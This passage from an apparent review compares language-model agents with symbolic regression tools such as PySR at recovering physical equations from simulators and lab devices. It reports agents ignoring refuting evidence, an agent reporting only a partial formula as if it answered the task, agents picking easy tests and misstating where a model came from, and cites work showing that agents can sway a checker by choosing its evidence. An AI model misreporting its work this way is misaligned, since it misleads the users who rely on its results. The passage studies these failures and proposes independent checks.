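These are selected examples, but a broader study by Ríos-García and colleagues, who analysed the reasoning records of agents in eight scientific fields, suggests that the pattern is common. As Wiemann and colleagues report, the agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records and revised a belief in response to refuting evidence in only 26%. This happened even in runs that reached the correct answer, so a benchmark that checks only the final equation would not detect it.

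Written records can make an agent look less careful than it was. Nägele and Marquardt told SciExplorer to state after every step which old hypotheses still fitted the data. It often left this out of its messages, although summaries of its internal reasoning suggested it had considered the question. The 68% figure may therefore include some evidence that agents considered but did not mention.

Wiemann and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 choose a single main cause of failure for each of the 50 public-world runs whose predictions missed the accuracy threshold. GPT-5.5 most often failed to consider the right kind of law. Claude Opus 4.7's own failures were more varied and included poor experiments and poor checking of its progress. The categories are rough because a model assigned them and could choose only one per run.

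The two kinds of failure need different remedies. An agent that never considers an alternating force needs more hypotheses, which could come from a second model or a formula search. If an agent instead submits a law that its own data refute, it needs a check outside the language model. The surrounding program could test the final equation on new inputs, including extreme ones, and reject it if the error is well above the noise. SciExplorer's polynomial, which left 92% of the variance unexplained in noise-free data, would have failed this test.

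## Agents and symbolic regression compared directly

When an agent recovers an equation that PySR misses, the agent may have searched better. It may also have had better data, because it ran its own experiments while PySR fitted a table. Telling these explanations apart takes four tests on the same simulator:

| | Numerical search | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data | PySR fits a table | A language model analyses the same table |
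| Chosen data | PySR fits inputs that a numerical rule chooses | An agent runs its own experiments |

Comparing two tests in the same row shows the effect of the searcher, and comparing two in the same column shows the effect of choosing the data. When an agent runs experiments but PySR works from a table, both factors change at once, so the comparison can't show which one mattered.

The methods should also have equal data, computing and prior knowledge. Each should get the same number of simulator outputs, with the same noise. Computing is harder to equalise, because PySR uses processor time and a language model uses tokens, but a study can cap both by price or running time. Differences in prior knowledge are the easiest to overlook. For example, an agent may get the variable names while PySR gets only a list of operators.

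### Where the existing studies fit

Most studies ran only two or three of the four tests. Derner, Kubalík and Babuška (2026), in *ASPIRE*, gave an agent, PySR and PySINDy measurements from the same three devices. Zhou, Wadekar and Zaldarriaga (2026), in *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations*, compared agents that query a program with several methods that fit a fixed table. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) compares four language-model programs with PySR on 12 fixed tables from LLM-SRBench. The next table shows which tests each study includes, counting random data as fixed:

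| Study | Numerical, fixed | Numerical, chosen | Language model, fixed | Language model, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derner and colleagues | yes | – | yes | – |
| *AgenticEvolve* | yes | – | yes | – |
| Haut and colleagues | yes | yes | – | – |
| Medina and colleagues | yes | yes | – | – |
| Wiemann and colleagues | – | – | yes | yes |
| Zheng and colleagues | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Zhou and colleagues | yes | – | yes | yes |
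| *LLM-AutoSciLab* | yes | yes | – | yes |

None of these studies ran all four tests. Of those that tested language models, only *LLM-AutoSciLab* also includes numerical search with chosen data. The others leave it out even though methods for it exist, including the committee methods of Haut, Medina and their colleagues. *LLM-ACES* also lists two programs, APPS-ODE and Active-SINDy, that choose new trajectories for differential equations without a language model.

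*AgenticEvolve* refits the candidate formulas from every method and selects one per method by the same rule, PySR's own score. Other studies often neglect this step, which prevents a method from losing only because its own selection rule picked a poor formula from a good list. However, the paper runs PySR with the settings from Xia and colleagues' study, which stop the search much earlier than the defaults do, and it runs each method only once per problem.

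Murphy varied the two factors separately within one program, MDA. In one test on the simulated chemical reactions, two versions started from the same three readings and chose the rest by the same rule. One version could use only nine standard laws, without a language model, and the other could ask a language model for new laws. The version with the language model did better, but a list of nine laws is a much weaker baseline than a formula search such as PySR. In another test, on 12 reactions, MDA either chose 12 further readings or took them at random. After 15 readings, its prediction error was about a third as large with chosen readings as with random ones. This is good evidence that choosing data helps MDA predict, but prediction error doesn't measure how often MDA finds the exact law.

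### Three comparisons on NewtonBench

*LLM-AutoSciLab* comes closest to the full comparison. Its program has GPT-4o-mini propose laws, queries the simulator where the proposals disagree most, and uses PySR to fit the results. The table shows how often each method found the right form from noise-free outputs. The chemistry problems are the 57 reactions that Murphy later used.

| Method | Data | NewtonBench laws | Chemistry laws |
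|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | fixed | 24% | 8% |
| Bayesian optimisation | chosen | 25% | 5% |
| Bayesian experimental design | chosen | 11% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | chosen | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini with code | chosen | 7% | 0% |
| LLM-AutoSciLab | chosen | 68% | 35% |

Choosing the data did not help numerical search on NewtonBench. The laws are short and the readings are exact, so almost any varied set of inputs probably contains enough information. PySR's formulas were numerically accurate for 75% of the laws, three times as many as it recovered.

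On the chemistry problems, which have seven inputs, some of them irrelevant, Bayesian experimental design recovered four times as large a share of the laws as PySR. It came close to LLM-AutoSciLab's overall score, but the two scores probably cover different sets of problems. The baselines' percentages are consistent with a test on 38 reactions, only three of them hard, while LLM-AutoSciLab's are consistent with a test on all 57, including 21 hard ones. If so, the paper's conclusion that Bayesian design collapses on hard reactions rests on three problems. On the nine easy reactions, Bayesian design recovered seven laws and LLM-AutoSciLab five.

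GPT-5 recovered about 89% of the NewtonBench laws when Zheng and colleagues let it query them directly without a code tool, which is more than LLM-AutoSciLab recovered with its weaker model. GPT-4o-mini's poor results therefore do not show that language models need PySR.

In an appendix, Zheng and colleagues also tested PySR on these laws. It recovered about as many laws as the models without extended reasoning, or more, but fewer than any reasoning model. Its predictions were much better than expected from its recovery rate. On the easy laws, only Gemini 2.5 Pro had a lower prediction error.

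They tested LLM-SR only on the speed of sound, because it needed 10,000 model calls per problem, about 1,000 times as many as their agent. LLM-SR and both agents in this table used GPT-4.1-mini:

| Method | Easy laws | Medium laws | Hard laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | 83% | 25% | 0% |
| LLM-SR | 80% | 67% | 20% |
| Agent without code | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent with code | 100% | 100% | 25% |

The agent with code did best in the table, but it chose its own data while the programs worked from fixed data, and Zheng and colleagues do not explain in the appendix how they sampled PySR's data. The comparison also used the speed of sound, the domain where language models did best on average. LLM-SR's raw formulas all scored zero, so Zheng and colleagues rounded the constants, simplified the formulas and judged them again. They report no such step for PySR, whose formulas often contain the same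 kind of numerical clutter.

*Explore, Then Commit* (Mandve and Fernando, 2026) tests a system in which a language model proposes laws, a program rather than the model chooses the inputs to measure, and the model then gives a final law in response to a fresh prompt. Mandve and Fernando ran 576 trials on NewtonBench laws with direct, noise-free queries. On medium-difficulty laws, with code available, the system raised GPT-4.1-mini's recovery rate from 17% to 40% and cut its average number of measurements from 22.5 to 8.6. GPT-4.1's recovery rate rose less, from 38% to 43%, while its average number of measurements fell from 43.0 to 8.9.

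Better-chosen inputs do not seem to be the reason. One version of the program picked inputs at random, and two picked inputs where the proposed laws disagreed. With code available, across both models, the two versions that used disagreement recovered 40 laws in 96 trials and the random version recovered 20 in 48, the same rate. The program used fewer measurements partly because the test limited it to four at a time, while the ordinary agents had no enforced limit.

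The system also gave the model numerical help that the ordinary agents lacked, including an automatic fit of log y to the logs of the inputs. In the running example,

ln F = ln k + ln m1 + ln m2 − 1.5·ln r

so four suitable noise-free readings would give all three exponents and the constant without any help from the language model. A fair baseline would give ordinary agents the same fit.

### The water-wave study: one formula in many pieces

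In June 2026, Zhou and colleagues ran their tests on a problem with no published answer. Their black box is a recursive program that calculates how strongly n waves on deep water interact. It returns an exact value for any allowed set of frequencies, but no formula.

Two of the waves point one way along a line and the rest point the other way. Let U be the smaller of the first two waves' squared frequencies, and let x₃, x₄ and x₅ be the squared frequencies of the other three waves in the five-wave case. Apart from a common factor, the strength is

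Φ = U² − Σ(U − xᵢ)₊² + Σ(U − xᵢ − xⱼ)₊²

where (z)₊ equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The first sum covers each of the three waves and the second covers each pair. The published formula has another term for all three together, but energy and momentum conservation always make it zero.

The formula changes whenever one of the brackets switches on or off. If every xᵢ is at least U, all the brackets are zero and Φ = U². If only x₃ and x₄ are below U, and so is their sum, then Φ = 2·x₃·x₄. For example, the frequencies 4 and −1 in one direction and −2, −3 and 2 in the other fall in the first region, with U = 1 and Φ = 1. The frequencies 4 and 5 in one direction and −1, −2 and −6 in the other fall in the second, with U = 16 and Φ = 8. The first region's formula would give 256 there, so an exact fit in one region can be useless in the next. Each extra wave doubles the number of terms in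 the general formula.

Zhou and colleagues gave PySR, DSR, Operon, LaSR and LLM-SR a fixed table of 750 points for the five-wave case, including the nearly 100 points the agents had used to build their formulas. None of the five programs recovered the formula, though Operon predicted best, with a median absolute error of 1.36 on new points. SciExplorer, the agent from the previous section, also failed when it had only the table, and none of its formulas contained a term that switches on and off.

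But the symbolic regression searches had small budgets. LLM-SR generated 100 candidates per run, compared with about 10,000 in its original tests. PySR ran 35 rounds with 12 populations, which is probably a few hundred thousand mutations instead of the usual few million. The formula above also takes 81 nodes to write with LaSR's operators, but LaSR could use at most 70 and DSR at most 64. Unless a much shorter equivalent exists, neither program could have returned the answer, however good its data. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test symbolic regression with adaptive queries, so it is still unclear how much the agents gained from choosing their own points.

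The single agents could query the recursive program as often as they liked and had to find a formula for any number of waves, which is harder than the five-wave task. Zhou and colleagues ran six agent configurations once with each of three prompts. One prompt contained a true hint, that a different polynomial applies in each region; another contained a false hint, that a single ratio of polynomials covers all frequencies; and the third contained no hint.

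| Prompt | Complete formula | Right pattern, some cases wrong | Correct in one region | No correct formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True hint | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No hint | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| False hint | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Only four of the 18 runs found the complete formula, all with the true hint. Without that hint, the agents did no better than PySR at finding the complete formula, though they found correct pieces that the table-fitting programs missed. One agent with the false hint derived the complete five-wave formula but could not extend it to more waves.

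Several agents rejected the false hint after exact values contradicted it, while others kept fitting ratios of polynomials. Agents given the false hint were also told to avoid widely separated frequencies, which are often the most informative, while agents given no hint were told to include them. The results therefore reflect both the hint and the advice about which frequencies to test.

Many agents stopped because they tested too narrowly or gave up after a failed attempt to combine the pieces. Without a hint, Codex 5.5 found the alternating sum but used ordinary powers in place of terms that become zero when their bracket is negative. If U is 16 and two of the squares are each 9, the bracket for that pair is 16 − 18 = −2. Its contribution should be zero, but in the five-wave case an ordinary square gives 4. None of the agent's 20 test points included such a case. Claude Opus 4.8, in its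 "max" setting, built a formula that passed 227 of 233 tests. It then reported only the formula for the simplest region, which it called the physically relevant one, although the prompt asked for all allowed frequencies.

Zhou and colleagues then built teams of three agents. Two "students" worked on the formula in different ways, and a lead agent wrote separate code to test their proposals in regions the students had not used. Without any hints, a team of Claude Opus 4.8 agents found the complete formula in two rounds, and a Codex 5.5 team found it in three.

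Chance alone is unlikely to explain the teams' success. If teams and single agents were equally likely to succeed, the teams would have both of the successes among the eight no-hint runs only one time in 28. But the teams had advantages besides a separate checker. The Codex team made 379 tool calls, compared with 52 for the single Codex agent. Zhou and colleagues had also studied the single agents' failures on this problem and required the teams to test the cases those agents had missed. Running a single agent with the same budget and list of tests would show whether the separate checker was necessary.

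A Claude Opus 4.8 team later found a new formula for six waves, three in each direction. One version failed in a new region, and the team saw from the errors that it needed corrections for pairs of boundaries. The revised formula matched the recursive program exactly at 140 test points, and human researchers have since verified it. This result is better evidence that the approach works on new problems, because nobody could have built the answer into the tests.

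### ASPIRE: the same devices for agent, PySR and PySINDy

Derner and colleagues measured a wheeled robot, a motor-driven disc with dry friction, and a fermenter whose air pressure depended on a valve and an air supply. Their program, ASPIRE, gives the data to a language model (GPT-6.1 Sol in this study) and lets it choose how to model each device, provided the result is a closed formula or a set of them.

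The agent ran five times on each device with a description of the system, and five times "blind", with anonymous column names and no description. PySR and PySINDy each ran with default and tuned settings. Tuning gave PySR extra functions such as sine and hyperbolic tangent, and selected its formula by how well it simulated the training data. The table gives average errors when each model simulated new trajectories:

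| Method | Robot position (m) | Disc angle (rad) | Fermenter pressure (bar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, described | 0.043 | 0.042 | 0.023 |
| Agent, blind | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.023 |
| PySR, default | 0.050 | 0.144 | 0.042 |
| PySR, tuned | 0.056 | 0.036 | 0.075 |
| PySINDy, default | 0.214 | 0.267 | 0.263 |
| PySINDy, tuned | 0.153 | 0.269 | 0.028 |

The agent had the lowest average error on the robot and the fermenter. On the disc, tuned PySR had a slightly lower average error than the described agent, but the difference is only about 1.5 standard errors, so Derner and colleagues reasonably treat it as a tie. PySR with only the four arithmetic operators did much worse there because gravity's pull on the disc depends on the sine of its angle. PySINDy could not express a sine either, since its library contained only polynomials up to degree two.

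The agent's lead on the fermenter is hard to attribute to better searching. PySR and PySINDy fitted only the training data. In 18 of the 20 runs on the disc and the fermenter, the agent fitted its final model to the training and validation data together, which doubled the data for the fermenter. PySR and PySINDy also fitted the rate of change, while the agent could fit whole simulated trajectories, which the test measured. A fairer comparison would refit the constants in PySR's formulas to the same trajectories. The robot had no validation data, so this objection applies less to its result.

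These are real devices with no known true equation, so the study measures prediction and physical plausibility instead of exact recovery.

The description of the disc included a formal requirement that, at rest and with no voltage, the disc must never accelerate away from its equilibrium. All 12 models from PySR and PySINDy, which had not been given this requirement, violated it. None of the agent's 22 candidate models for the described disc had a demonstrated violation. But when Derner and colleagues applied the requirement to the five models that the agent recommended without a description, all five violated it too, so the difference came from being given the requirement. The violations that the checker found for tuned PySR were also small, with accelerations below 1.5 rad/s², while gravity could produce about 112 rad/s² in one of the agent's models.

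The description did not reduce the test error on any device, so the agent's accuracy did not depend on recognising the system and recalling its equation. The description did change the form of the models. With it, the agent modelled the fermenter as a balance of gas flowing in and out, with an average of 5.6 fitted constants, while without it the agent used cubic polynomials with 19. All five disc models written with the description allowed the disc to stick at rest, and none of those written without it did. The test barely measured this difference, because less than a quarter of its data came from trajectories where the disc came to rest.

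### What the runs cost

An ASPIRE run cost $0.96 to $3.38 in model fees, and average running times ranged from 9 to 21 minutes across tasks. PySR had no model fees and took 4 to 31 minutes on one processor core for each quantity it fitted. The agent's cost hardly matters for problems of this size.

Harder problems can cost much more. At list prices, the Codex team's solution to the water-wave problem cost about $14 and the Claude team's about $83. Finding the new six-wave formula cost about $353 and took 14 hours. Zhou and colleagues have no token counts for the single agents, so they can't say how much more the teams cost.

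These comparisons can reverse depending on how long a simulator call takes. If each call takes a second, PySR can have thousands of data points within a few hours, and an agent that needs only nine has little advantage. Mandve and Fernando's system saved GPT-4.1-mini 14 measurements, and if each took a day on a large computer, those measurements would cost more than all the model fees in the ASPIRE study.

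### How to check an agent's equation

An agent's own report that its equation passed every test is weak evidence, because the agent may have seen the answers or chosen easy tests. To keep the agent from seeing the answers, ASPIRE stores the test data where the agent's tools can't reach them. It also records the agent's recommended model before calculating any test errors. After each run, it searches the agent's files and messages for values from the test data. It found 16 matches in 30 runs, and Derner and colleagues traced all of them to coincidences. With a simulator, the user can go further and generate the test data only after the agent submits its equation.

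Someone other than the agent should choose the test inputs. Claude's water-wave formula failed on six of 233 random inputs, or 2.6%. A formula with that failure rate has a (1 − 0.026)²⁰, or 59%, chance of passing 20 random tests, and about a 2% chance of passing 142, the number the Claude team's lead agent ran. More tests do not help if they all come from the same narrow set. Another single agent, Fugu, tested its formula on 500 inputs for each of five numbers of waves and found no errors, but the formula left out a wave whose term rarely mattered for the inputs Fugu drew. Oikonomou and Raonic (2026) show in *The Verifier Is Part of the Simulator* that an agent that chooses which evidence a checker sees can change the verdict without changing the underlying data.

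The test inputs should therefore include values well outside the agent's range and points on both sides of any suspected boundary. The score must also count missing predictions as failures. Mandve and Fernando found a submitted law that gave a value at only 770 of 4,259 valid test points, yet received an ordinary-looking error score because the scoring program ignored the rest.

Agents also need repeated runs. On the disc, the errors of the described agent's five recommended models ranged from 0.029 to 0.046 radians, so a single run could have placed the agent clearly ahead of tuned PySR or clearly behind it. A small number of failures also leaves the success rate uncertain. Even if all six no-hint agents in the water-wave study had the same chance of success, their six failures would be compatible with a success rate as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level.

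A user can compare the agent's account of its work with the log of what it did. Derner and colleagues checked five items in the record of each of the 30 recommended models, such as whether the agent had interpreted every term correctly and whether it had fitted the constants it listed as fitted. Claude Opus 5.5 made the first assessment, and the researchers verified it by hand. Of the 150 items, 132 were fully satisfactory and 18 were partly satisfactory.

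Half of the 18 concerned the agent's explanation of where the model's structure came from. In some cases, the agent credited an analysis it had run only after choosing the structure. The constants in the records always matched the values the agent's code produced. For someone who wants a simulator's equation, a wrong account of its origin does less harm than a wrong constant, but it can make a guess look like a conclusion from the data.
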